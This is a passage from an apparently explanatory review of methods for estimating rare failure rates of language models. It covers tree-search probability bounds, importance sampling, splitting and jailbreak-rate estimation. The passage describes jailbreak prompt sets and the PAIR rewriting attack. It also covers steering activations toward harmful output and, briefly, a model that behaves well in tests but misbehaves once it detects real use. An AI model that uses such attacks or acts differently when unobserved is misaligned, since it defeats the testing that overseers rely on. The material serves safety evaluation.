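2. Use embeddings to measure how similar the original prompt's responses are to each other, and how similar they are to the changed prompt's responses.
3. Compute how far apart these two sets of similarities are.
4. Shuffle all the responses into two random groups and compute the same number again, many times.

The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. If the wording had no effect, a p-value below 5% would come up at most 5% of the time.

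Testing many paraphrases requires a stricter threshold. With 20 paraphrases and a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm, each p-value must be at or below 0.25% to count as significant. Five responses to each prompt are then too few. Ten responses can be divided into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so even perfect separation gives a p-value of about 0.4%.

Rauba and colleagues tried the test on role instructions rather than paraphrases. Telling GPT-4 to act as a comedian detectably changed its answers to a medical question, but telling it to act as a doctor or a nurse did not. The researchers stress that finding no detectable change doesn't show that the two sets of possible responses are the same. This is a serious gap for safety, because if a rewording raises the chance of a harmful response from zero to 1%, a sample of 20 responses has an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones.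 The test can also flag a harmless change in tone, because it checks for differences of any kind.

### Estimating how much of a neighborhood fails

A tester can estimate what share of wordings fail, rather than ask whether any do. A method called RoMA does this for classifiers, using the model's confidence as well as its answers. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) make up to 1,000 altered versions of a sentence and record the classifier's confidence in the runner-up label for each. If these values follow a normal curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the probability that the classifier chooses the runner-up label.

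With two labels, the runner-up wins when its confidence passes 50%. If its confidence averages 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the threshold is three standard deviations away, and the estimated failing share is 0.13%. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the estimate would be about 3 in 10 million. A thousand samples would almost never contain a failure that rare, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that confidence follows a normal curve far beyond the observed values.

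Levy and colleagues checked RoMA against exact counting, which splits the input region into ever smaller pieces until each is provably safe or unsafe. On the six small networks where exact counting finished, the two methods differed by at most one percentage point. That is a small error for these networks, which failed on between 10.6% and 95% of their regions. It would matter much more for five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where RoMA estimated the failing share at between 0.8% and 2.8%, but exact counting hadn't finished on those after 24 hours, so there were no exact figures to compare with RoMA's estimates.

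They then applied RoMA to two versions of a BERT classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When they swapped words for others with similar embeddings, the better version kept the right label for 97.2% of the altered reviews. The confidence values fitted a normal curve for 82% of the reviews. Some swaps may not preserve a review's meaning, because the word embeddings they used often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, and swapping one for the other should change the label.

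For typos, the values did not fit a normal curve. There are few enough ways to replace one letter in a short review that Levy and colleagues could test every one. The exact result was 94.61%, compared with an estimate of 94.44% from a sample. The estimate was close even though the assumption of a normal curve failed, because the sample was used only to estimate an average. The complete check also identifies every single-letter typo that causes an error.

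A model's behavior on the original prompt can be a misleading guide to its behavior on similar prompts. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found that random changes to a prompt often shift a model's internal scores in one direction instead of scattering them evenly around the original value. They call this perturbation-induced bias.

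The bias affects how much can be guaranteed. Take the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one's. Let V be the variance of the change in margin across altered prompts, and φ the largest failing share that the tester will accept. A standard inequality guarantees that at most φ of the altered prompts fail if

**original margin > average drop in margin + √(V / φ).**

Suppose the original margin is 2, the changes have a standard deviation of 0.3, and φ is 10%. The last term is 0.95. If the margin drops by 0.8 on average, the right side is 1.75 and the guarantee holds. If it drops by 1.2 on average, the right side is 2.15 and the guarantee fails, even though the standard deviation is the same.

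Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate the shift and subtract it from the model's scores. They tested this correction with prompt format changes and with text changes such as typos and invisible characters, on tasks where such changes were known to hurt performance. For Qwen-3-8B with format changes, the share of examples with a guarantee rose from 9.4% to 55.7%. The correction also lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts, by about 3% in that case and by 16% for Llama-3.1-8B with text changes.

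Like synonym smoothing, this gives a guarantee for a modified model. The guarantee allows one altered prompt in ten to fail and applies only to random changes of the kind used to estimate the shift. Zhou and colleagues did not test paraphrases, which can alter every word of a prompt.

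## How much of what a model might answer to one prompt can be covered?

A chatbot that samples its responses can answer a single prompt in a vast number of ways. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10^165 possible 32-token responses.

Unlike prompts, responses are assigned probabilities by the model itself. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can compute the exact probability of a given response with a single pass of the model over the text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older model, Llama 1 13B, continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model produces the novel's exact next words 14.3% of the time. Two slightly different versions have probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so these three responses together cover more than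 a third of the total probability.

Coverage of one prompt's responses can be measured as the total probability of the responses that a judge has checked. If the checked safe responses have a total probability of 70% and the checked violations 5%, the chance of a safe response is between 70% and 95%. This range needs no confidence level because it holds whether the unchecked 25% is all safe, all violations or a mix.

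The number of responses that hold most of the probability depends on the model and the length of the response. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures it with the branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average uncertainty as the model's real choices. Training a model to be a chatbot sharply reduces this number, in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. On science questions, two reasoning models had a branching factor of 1.23. At that rate, a 32-token response is as uncertain as a choice among 750 equally likely options, and a 1,000-token response is as uncertain as a choice among 10^90. The full range of possible responses is wider, because Yang and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens at each step.

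### Searching the tree of responses

The possible responses form a tree that starts from an empty response and adds one token at each branch. The probability of a partial response equals the total probability of all complete responses that begin with it, so a program can account for a whole branch without exploring it.

*BEAVER* uses this to compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a safe response. It works as follows:

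1. Take the most probable unfinished response and run the model on it once, to get the probability of each next token.
2. Add the resulting partial and complete responses to the tree.
3. Judge the complete responses as they come up, most probable first. Add the probability of safe ones to the lower bound, which starts at 0, and subtract the probability of violations from the upper bound, which starts at 1.
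4. Repeat until every unresolved response has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or until the computing budget runs out.

If a partial response breaks the rule no matter how it continues, the program can count all its continuations as violations without exploring them.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 or C with probability 0.1, and C is already a violation. The chance of a safe response is then at most 0.9. The program next runs the model on A. From there, the response ends safely with probability 0.5, becomes a violation with probability 0.1 and continues in some other way with probability 0.4. The bounds are now

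**lower bound = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30**

**upper bound = 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.84.**

Two runs of the model are enough to prove that at least 16% of responses are violations. Another 54% of the probability is unresolved, with 30% under B and 24% under A. The program would expand B next.

The program can stop early when a response violates a rule such as "never output this address". But if a judge evaluates the response as a whole, the program has to wait for the complete response, because a response can quote a dangerous instruction and then warn against it.

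Always expanding the most probable partial response provably takes the fewest runs to reach a given tolerance. Any search of this kind has to expand every partial response whose probability is above the tolerance, and this one expands no others. At a tolerance of 0.1%, fewer than 1,000 partial responses of any one length can be above it, so a search with a 32-token limit takes fewer than 32,000 runs.

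However, the tolerance limits each unresolved response but not their total. In a toy example, a model must write a command that lists files, and the judge forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. With a tolerance of 8%, the search stops after eight runs with bounds of 58% and 91%. Many branches, each below 8%, make up the 33-point gap. If the program stops as soon as a forbidden command appears, the search needs only five runs, and the upper bound falls to 83%.

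Real vocabularies are so large that the search also has to drop unlikely tokens. An earlier tool, from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), keeps the most probable tokens at each step and puts the rest of the probability into a separate end state. For the model Gemma, three tokens were enough on average to reach 90% of the probability at a step. But the losses compound, so keeping 90% at each of 32 steps could leave as little as 3.4% of the total. *BEAVER* keeps up to 99% at each step and treats everything it drops as possibly safe, so the upper bound remains valid.

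Even a heavily trimmed tree can reveal differences that an ordinary test misses. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) followed at most two tokens per step for eight steps. Four open-weight models produced no harmful responses to 100 harmful requests at temperature 0, yet the probability of harmful openings in their trees ranged from 0.2% to 21.1%. In a further test on 30 of the requests, each with 18 jailbreaks, prompts with higher probabilities of harmful openings tended to produce more harmful responses when sampled. A low probability is weak evidence of safety because the harm could be in the dropped branches or come after the eighth token.

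### Exact search or sampling?

The latest version of *BEAVER*, from November 2026, reports tests on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the three tasks had 300 prompts, all containing jailbreak instructions. The models completed email addresses in up to 16 tokens, and lines of code or offensive sentences in up to 32. A prompt counted as risky if the search proved that more than 10% of responses were violations, as safe if it proved that at most about 10% were, and as undecided if it proved neither.

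The baseline for the search was a program that samples whole responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, the search certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky, with 4.4 times fewer runs of the model. On code, it certified 1.2 times as many with 1.5 times fewer runs. On email addresses, the two methods gave almost the same verdicts, but sampling took 13 times as many runs. Sampling is wasteful here because it generates a full response each time, and a repeated response adds nothing to the total.

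The sampling program is a weak baseline because it counts only the exact probability of each response it has seen. An ordinary tester would instead count the violations in a sample. On the toxicity task, at least 68% of Gemma-3-12B's responses were violations on average. Ten responses to a typical prompt would therefore include about seven violations, which gives a 95% interval that starts at 35%, far above the 10% threshold. Generating those ten responses takes at most 320 runs of the model, while the search averaged 595. However, a 95% interval can be wrong for about 15 of 300 prompts, whereas the search can't be wrong about any of them, given the model's probabilities and the judge's verdicts.

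The cost of exact search also rises quickly as the tolerance falls. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on code:

| Tolerance | Runs per prompt | Average gap between bounds | Prompts left open (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 219 | 39 points | 176 |
| 0.1% | 1,161 | 25 points | 143 |
| 0.01% | 6,126 | 15 points | 99 |

If this trend continued, the search would need tens of millions of runs per prompt to narrow the gap to one point, while sampling would give a 95% interval one point wide with about 38,000 responses, or 1.2 million runs. The search is clearly better than sampling for email addresses, where it took only 15 to 26 runs per prompt, about as much compute as one or two full-length responses, and left an average gap of at most 4.3 points.

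These results are for temperature 1 with no limits on unlikely tokens. Chatbots often run with narrower settings, which make the search easier. At temperature 0.7 with typical limits on unlikely tokens, the number of open code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9. A developer can verify the model under the settings that users will get. Even with identical settings, repeating the analysis changed the verdict on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts, because the server's token probabilities varied slightly between runs. The bounds are therefore exact only for the probabilities that the server returned in that run.

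The judge matters more in exact search than in ordinary sampling because it has to check thousands of partial responses. For toxicity, the average tree had about 3,400 entries, and the classifier that judged them used 73% of the computing time. A person could review a few dozen sampled responses but not a tree of that size, so exact search needs an automatic judge, and the judge's mistakes affect its results. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising the classifier's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. The length limit also hides some failures, since a response that first becomes toxic at token 33 counts as safe.

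The search also needs the model's token probabilities, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial chatbots. They can still estimate how much of the distribution their samples have covered, using a 1953 method called the Good-Turing estimate. It uses the share of sampled responses that occur exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next response will be new. If 300 of 1,000 responses occur once, about 30% of the distribution is still unseen. An error formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of error, at 95% confidence, of 16 percentage points for 1,000 responses and 1.6 for 100,000.

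For long responses, almost every sample is different, so the estimated unseen share is close to 100%. A tester can still bound the failure probability with the methods from the second section.

### Exact bounds for sampled prompts

*BEAVER* combines exact bounds for each prompt with a confidence interval over randomly drawn prompts, as described in the first section. This makes it possible to distinguish chatbots A and B from that section. Chatbot A always fails on 1% of prompts, and those prompts would count as risky. Chatbot B has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, which is below the 10% threshold, so none of its prompts would count as risky.

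The result is stronger when fewer prompts stay open. On email addresses, the search settled all 300 prompts for Qwen3-4B and found 153 risky, so the 95% interval for the risky share is 45% to 57%. On code, it found 103 risky and 54 safe and left 143 open. The published interval of 29% to 40% counts the open prompts as not risky, so only its lower end is valid for the true share. If all the open prompts were risky, that share could be as high as 86%.

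The prompt distributions in these tests are also small enough to check completely. The email task has 10,000 prompts, made by combining each of 50 requests with 200 jailbreak texts. The search takes about 0.4 seconds per prompt when many prompts run in parallel, so it could cover the whole list in a little over an hour. Checking every prompt would remove the need for a confidence interval, but the result would still cover only 50 names from one leaked collection of emails.

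### Proving that harm is possible

Nazeri and colleagues search a similar tree but look only for harmful responses. They first average the model's internal activity over 64 harmful example responses and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference as a direction associated with harm. The search then favors partial responses that are both probable and close to this direction, and it adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The total is a proved lower bound on the chance of a harmful response. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less, but the bound is still valid.

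The tests used requests for help with dangerous or illegal acts, with responses of up to 128 tokens. Sampling with the same small budget found no harmful responses to any of them. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, sampling gave an interval of 0% to 5.2% for the probability of a harmful response, while the search proved that the probability is at least 4 in 10 million. For Phi-4, the highest lower bound was only 3 in 100 trillion.

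These numbers prove that a harmful response is possible, but they give little information about how often it occurs. In the Llama case, the true rate could be anywhere between 4 in 10 million and 5%, a more than 100,000-fold difference. Since the method gives no upper bound on the rate, it can never show that a model is safe. Most of these tests judged responses using a short list of words, which has the same weakness as the "bleach" check in the first section.

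*BEAVER* reimplements Nazeri and colleagues' method and compares it with its own on 50 prompts per task. With the same budget for each prompt, the reimplemented method certified fewer prompts as risky in all four comparisons, for example 20 instead of 47 for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity. However, the test only required proof that more than 10% of responses were violations, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for much rarer harm. In one of their cases, the model gave a harmful answer after a first token that it rarely chooses. A search that stops at a tolerance of 0.1% could leave such a branch unexplored.

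Exact search works especially well for text that a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues keep the 20 most probable partial responses at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that differ from the original text by only a few tokens. For a *Gatsby* passage and Llama 2 7B, this gave a lower bound of about 1% on the probability that the model reproduces the passage almost word for word. The bound is 89% of the estimate from 10,000 sampled responses, but it took only about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, which contained no near copies. Counting near copies as well as exact ones also raised the share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B reproduces at least once in 1,000 tries from 1.42% to 2.57%.

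Memorized text is easy to find because the model gives a few specific responses a high probability. The probability of safe behavior is usually spread over many more responses. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a small probability, so a search may miss most of them even if the model almost always refuses. This makes it easier to prove that a model leaks a particular text than that it reliably refuses a request.

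### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, far too many for an exact search. *BEAVER* therefore sampled the reasoning and searched only the 32-token answers that followed. It took 50 reasoning samples for each of 10 prompts per task, from two models.

On code, the researchers looked at reasoning that contained a draft with no detected security flaw. For one model, 22% of these drafts led to an answer that the search certified as risky, and for the other, 49% did. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line, and the answer then added it. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the risk, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models reasoned one way and answered another.

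When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, a risky answer followed only 3.0% and 5.8% of the time. Even so, the search could certify few of the other answers as safe. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, it certified one of the 301 answers that followed a decision to refuse, because the refusals could be worded in so many ways.

Whether a prompt is judged risky or safe also depends on which reasoning the model happens to produce. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some samples of reasoning and safe after others. Evaluators therefore have to combine exact bounds on the answer with many samples of reasoning, so the overall result is again statistical.

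An agent's context includes text that the model didn't write, such as web pages, error messages and the output of other programs. The model's token probabilities don't measure how likely that text is to appear. New information can also widen the model's own choices. Yang and colleagues found that models usually become more predictable as a response continues, but feedback that upset part of an agent's plan raised the branching factor of its next step.

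A tester could still record one situation and compute exact bounds on the agent's next command, which may be only a few tokens long. Those bounds would apply only to that command in that situation, so they wouldn't cover harm that arises from several commands that each look harmless. Estimating how often that happens requires sampling complete runs of the task.

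## How can failures too rare to appear in a sample be estimated?

Plain sampling measures a failure only if the failure turns up in the sample. With n independent draws and a failure probability p, the estimated rate has a relative error of about

**1 / √(n × p).**

Estimating a failure rate p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p draws, enough to see about 100 failures. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 10⁻⁵, which takes 10 million draws. Ruling out a rate higher than p takes only about 3/p draws if none of them fail, by the zero-failure bound from the second section. But that bound can't distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a trillion.

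### Importance sampling

One way to save draws is to make failures common and then correct for having done so. Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution Q instead of the original D. It weights each failing input x by

**D(x) / Q(x),**

the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. The total weight of the failures, divided by the number of draws, estimates the failure probability under D.

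Suppose a chatbot fails whenever a prompt begins with one trigger token, which has probability 10⁻⁶ under D. The tester draws that token half the time instead, so each hit has a weight of 10⁻⁶ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. If 50 of 100 draws are hits, the estimate is

**50 × (2 × 10⁻⁶) / 100 = 10⁻⁶.**

The number of hits typically varies by about 5, so the relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need 100 million draws to reach the same relative error.

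The saving in draws depends on knowing the trigger. If the tester's search never finds it, the draws contain no failures and the estimate is zero. A partly successful search can be more misleading. Suppose a second trigger has probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, bringing the true failure probability to 10⁻⁵. The tester knows only the first trigger, uses it in half the draws, and takes the other half from D. Nearly every run of 100 draws will give an estimate of 10⁻⁶, which is ten times too low. About one run in 2,200 will happen to draw the second trigger. That draw gets a weight of 2, so the estimate is about 2%, which is 2,000 times too high.

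The average over many such runs is exactly 10⁻⁵, which makes the estimator unbiased. But a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get the wrong answer and see no sign that anything is missing.

### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare failure in steps. It needs a score that measures how close an input comes to failing, and it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from D and score them.
2. Keep the 100 with the highest scores, and use the lowest of those scores as a threshold.
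3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again. Change each copy at random many times, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold. The other rules for accepting changes keep the inputs in the proportions that D would give them.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the point of failure, then multiply the shares that survived.

If 10% of samples survive at each of six levels, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. Engineers have used a version of this method, called subset simulation, to estimate the reliability of structures for over two decades.

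Each level involves estimating a probability of 10%, which takes few draws. If all the inputs at a level were independent, 5,400 per level would give a relative error of about 4% at each level and 10% for the product. The total would be 32,400 inputs, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. In practice the copies resemble each other, so the error is larger, and every attempted change requires another run of the model.

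The score has to rise gradually as prompts get closer to causing a failure. If a chatbot misbehaves only after an exact passphrase, and a passphrase with one wrong letter scores no higher than any other prompt, the levels can't guide the search toward the failure.

### Four estimators on small models

Wu and Hilton tested estimators on three transformers small enough to check the answers by brute force. The models have one, two and four layers and were trained on web text and Python code. An output counts as a failure if the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token, called the target.

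They used eight input distributions with prompts of 21 to 34 tokens:

- random hexadecimal strings
- capitalized words of the kind that appear in Python names
- Python tokens ending with a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
- capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:"
- English words
- Spanish tokens
- a spelling pattern that begins "A for American R for Return"

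Apart from the fixed parts, each distribution draws every token independently, so most of the prompts are gibberish.

Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts for each model and distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimator about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. In that many runs, plain sampling would hit the most common targets an average of 0.66 times and the rarest 0.00007 times.

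Two of the four estimators use importance sampling. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, raises the probability of each token at each position according to how much that token raises the target's score on average. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens of the prompt match. The second, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time and spending more of its steps on prompts that give the target a high score. Wu and Hilton adapted how it proposes changes from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks.

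The other two estimators run the model on ordinary prompts, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally) or its output scores, and extrapolate from them, without searching for a prompt that produces the target. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation. The simpler of the two, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, much as RoMA, described in the fifth section, does with a classifier's confidence.

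Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each prompt's final activation into two parts, one along a direction that makes the target output more likely and one containing everything else. It then combines each first part with every second part. This produces 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 prompts, and the method counts how many would produce the target output.

Suppose the target needs an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs in one prompt in 1,000. About 66 of the 65,536 prompts would have each value, so about 66 × 66 of the 4.3 billion combinations would have both, which gives an estimated rate of one in a million. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent. If the unusual values always occur together, the true rate is one in 1,000, and if they never do, it is zero.

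To score the estimates, Wu and Hilton used a loss based on r, the true probability divided by the estimate:

**loss = r − ln r − 1.**

A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss. They therefore adjusted every estimator's results with a fitted formula, ax^c + b, which turns a zero into a small positive number. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions, where lower is better:

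| Estimator | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best-fitting number for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The first row represents plain sampling, in which a target would almost never appear. Importance sampling did best on all three models, but its estimates were still rough. An estimator would score 1.48 if its estimates were all too low by a factor of 3.8 or all too high by a factor of 11.

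The random walk overtook the independent-token method as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The gap was widest on the spelling pattern, where the losses on the four-layer model were 0.55 for the random walk and 2.30 for the independent-token method. On Spanish tokens, though, the independent-token method did better at every size.

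### Estimating without finding an example

The methods that search for failing inputs did best, but Wu and Hilton still want methods that don't. Importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failure, so it helps least when failures are hardest to find. It also gives developers no new way to fix a model, because training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate means finding failing inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training.

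Their example of a hopeless search is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random instead gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The same problem arises in safety testing if a model behaves well in tests but misbehaves when it finds a clue that it is in real use. Even if testers define a distribution that gives every possible clue some tiny probability, a search might never find one.

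The hash example also shows the weakness of extrapolation. Suppose someone altered the function to also return the chosen output for a secret set of inputs. Ordinary samples would look the same, and an estimate that treats the output as random would be wrong. Detecting the change would require using the function's code or, for a network, its weights.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition is only a first step. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its loss fell but leveled off above that of importance sampling. They attribute this to the assumption that the two parts of the decomposition are independent.

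*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes newer work by Wilson Wu and colleagues that estimates a network's average output from its weights alone, without running any samples. This method can outperform sampling, even on rare events. So far it applies to wide networks with random weights and simple random inputs. Training adds structure to a network that the method has not yet had to handle.

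### A ranking that depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu also reran Wu and Hilton's benchmark, and the ranking changed. They dropped the fitted adjustment because it uses the true probabilities, which a tester is trying to estimate. They replaced the loss with one that stays finite when an estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They also fixed a bug in the public code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the same routine and expected them to make no difference, but Parulekar and Liu report that the fix improves the method's results.

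Another estimator applies splitting to activations instead of prompts. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary prompts and scores each by how far the target output falls behind the model's top choice. At each level it keeps the best 40%, copies them, and moves the copies at random. Because each level keeps 40%, estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels. The estimator changes activations directly, so it runs only the model's last step each time.

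These are the average losses on the four-layer model:

| Estimator | Equal penalties | Heavier penalty for underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent-token importance sampling | 707 | 538,000 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 380 | 279,000 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting on activations | 28 | 4,547 |

Both importance samplers now rank last. For the rarest targets, they often found no prompt that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero, which the fitted adjustment had hidden. Their exact scores are not very informative because they depend on the size of the penalty Parulekar and Liu chose for an estimate of zero.

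The ranking of the other two methods reverses between the columns. The heavier penalty is essentially Wu and Hilton's loss, which is 992 for an estimate 1,000 times too low and 5.9 for one 1,000 times too high. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, so it rarely incurs the larger loss. Splitting is closer on average but sometimes far too low. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on the use. An auditor checking for catastrophic risks might prefer a method that tends to overestimate, while a developer who has to investigate every alarm might not.

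However, a heavy enough penalty for underestimates gives useless answers good scores. An estimator that returned 100% for every target would score between 10.5 and 19.7 in the right-hand column, far better than any method in the table. With equal penalties, it would score about 6,300 on a target with a probability of one in 10 million.

Even the best scores in the middle column correspond to large errors. A method would score 28 if every estimate were off by a factor of about 250. A few very bad estimates account for much of the error, and repeating the analysis doesn't identify them. Parulekar and Liu ran splitting five times on each of 264 targets, some of which they chose because the method had badly underestimated them. The five runs typically agreed to within about 26%. But the errors varied widely between targets, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 5 to 1,260, depending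 on the model and distribution.

The likely cause is the shape of the curve that the method fits to ordinary activations. The splitting method draws samples from this curve, so its estimate depends on how quickly the curve falls off where there are no data. On hexadecimal strings, a normal curve gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of 12 targets. Parulekar and Liu's default, a heavier-tailed curve, did so for one target, and a curve with an even heavier tail did so for none. The curve can also lead the method to activations that no prompt produces.

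The true probabilities in this benchmark are also uncertain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion draws contain about four hits, so the formula at the start of this section gives a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out targets with fewer than 20 or 50 hits, splitting with equal penalties no longer beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on every model. On the two- and four-layer models, splitting did better for targets rarer than about 5 in 10 million and worse for more common ones. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per target.

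### Jailbreaks in a population of users

*SCARCE* applies subset simulation to a question closer to deployment: how often a chatbot will give in to a jailbreak when only a small fraction of its users are trying one. Wang and colleagues call this fraction η and assume that ordinary users never cause a violation, so

**overall jailbreak rate = η × success rate of the attacks.**

In the PAIR attack method, one language model keeps rewriting a request in response to another's replies. PAIR attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 5–25% of the time, depending on the turn of the conversation. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the overall rate of successful attacks is between 5 and 25 in 100,000.

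Splitting requires a score, and there is no obvious measure of how close a response is to a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues build one from Llama Guard, the safety classifier they also use as their judge. They reduce its internal activations for each response to a single number, the position along the direction in which the activations vary most. They then use subset simulation to estimate how often this number passes a threshold.

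Passing the threshold isn't the same as being a jailbreak, so a calibration step corrects the result. From labeled examples they measure the precision, which is the share of responses above the threshold that are jailbreaks, and the recall, which is the share of jailbreaks that are above it. Then

**jailbreak rate = rate above threshold × precision / recall.**

For example, if 4 in 100,000 responses pass the threshold, 90% of those are jailbreaks, and 30% of all jailbreaks pass, the estimated jailbreak rate is 4 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 12 in 100,000.

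The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, for values of η from 0.1% to 10%. But the reference values came from a limited set of conversations and had a margin of error of about 28%. Wang and colleagues accept that the 2.6% shows agreement within that margin, not accuracy about the true rate. The agreement is also less surprising than it looks, because the calibration formula returns a set's jailbreak rate exactly, whatever the score measures, if the precision, the recall and the rate above the threshold all come from that same set of responses.

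Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't need a rare-event method either. The failures are rare only because the attack success rate is multiplied by η, which they choose. A tester could measure a success rate of 5–25% to within 10% by running 300 to 1,900 ordinary attacks, then multiply by any η. Subset simulation would be more useful if ordinary users could also cause rare violations, but the formula assumes they can't.

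The other experiment, on a classifier of handwritten digits, had an average failure rate of 0.4%, which isn't very rare. The best five scores gave accurate results, but they used about 660,000 to 715,000 queries per image, compared with a million for the plain sampling that supplied the true values.

The results also depend on choices that don't carry over between settings. The score that worked best on digits had a mean error of about 4,000% on jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack, the old calibration gave an error of about 42%, and they had to remeasure precision and recall to reduce it to 2.9%. A small η also makes the method very sensitive to false alarms. With 999 ordinary users for every attacker, the estimate doubles if an ordinary query is a thousandth as likely as an attack to pass the threshold.

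*SCARCE* guarantees that, under its assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times too high. This gives a lower bound on the true probability, so an estimate of 10⁻⁴ implies, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁶. Wang and colleagues call the guarantee an upper envelope and write that users can therefore trust the reported probability as an upper bound, but the guarantee does not limit how far the true probability could exceed the estimate.

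### Rare responses to one prompt

The methods described so far estimate how often rare inputs cause a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses importance sampling on the responses to one fixed prompt. It estimates the elicitation probability by sampling from a modified, less safe version of the model.

The unsafe version is the original model with a direction added to its activations. This direction is associated with harmful responses and is similar to the one Nazeri and colleagues used to guide their search. Each harmful response gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If these probabilities are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, the weight is 10⁻⁴.

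Long responses cause a problem because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the two models' token probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on every token, the weight changes by a factor of 17,000 over 200 tokens. Angell and colleagues limit this by having the unsafe version write only the beginning of the response and the original model write the rest, where every ratio is 1. They can also blend the two models' token probabilities. They search on 10% of the prompts to choose how strongly to alter the model, how much to blend, and when to switch back to the original.

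They first measured how common rare harmful responses are, using 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak and drawing 10,000 responses to each at temperature 1:

| Model | Requests with a harmful response at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

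The right-hand column is sensitive to errors by the judge, an automatic classifier. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even if the model never did anything harmful. Importance sampling doesn't avoid this problem, because it weights wrongly flagged responses like any others.

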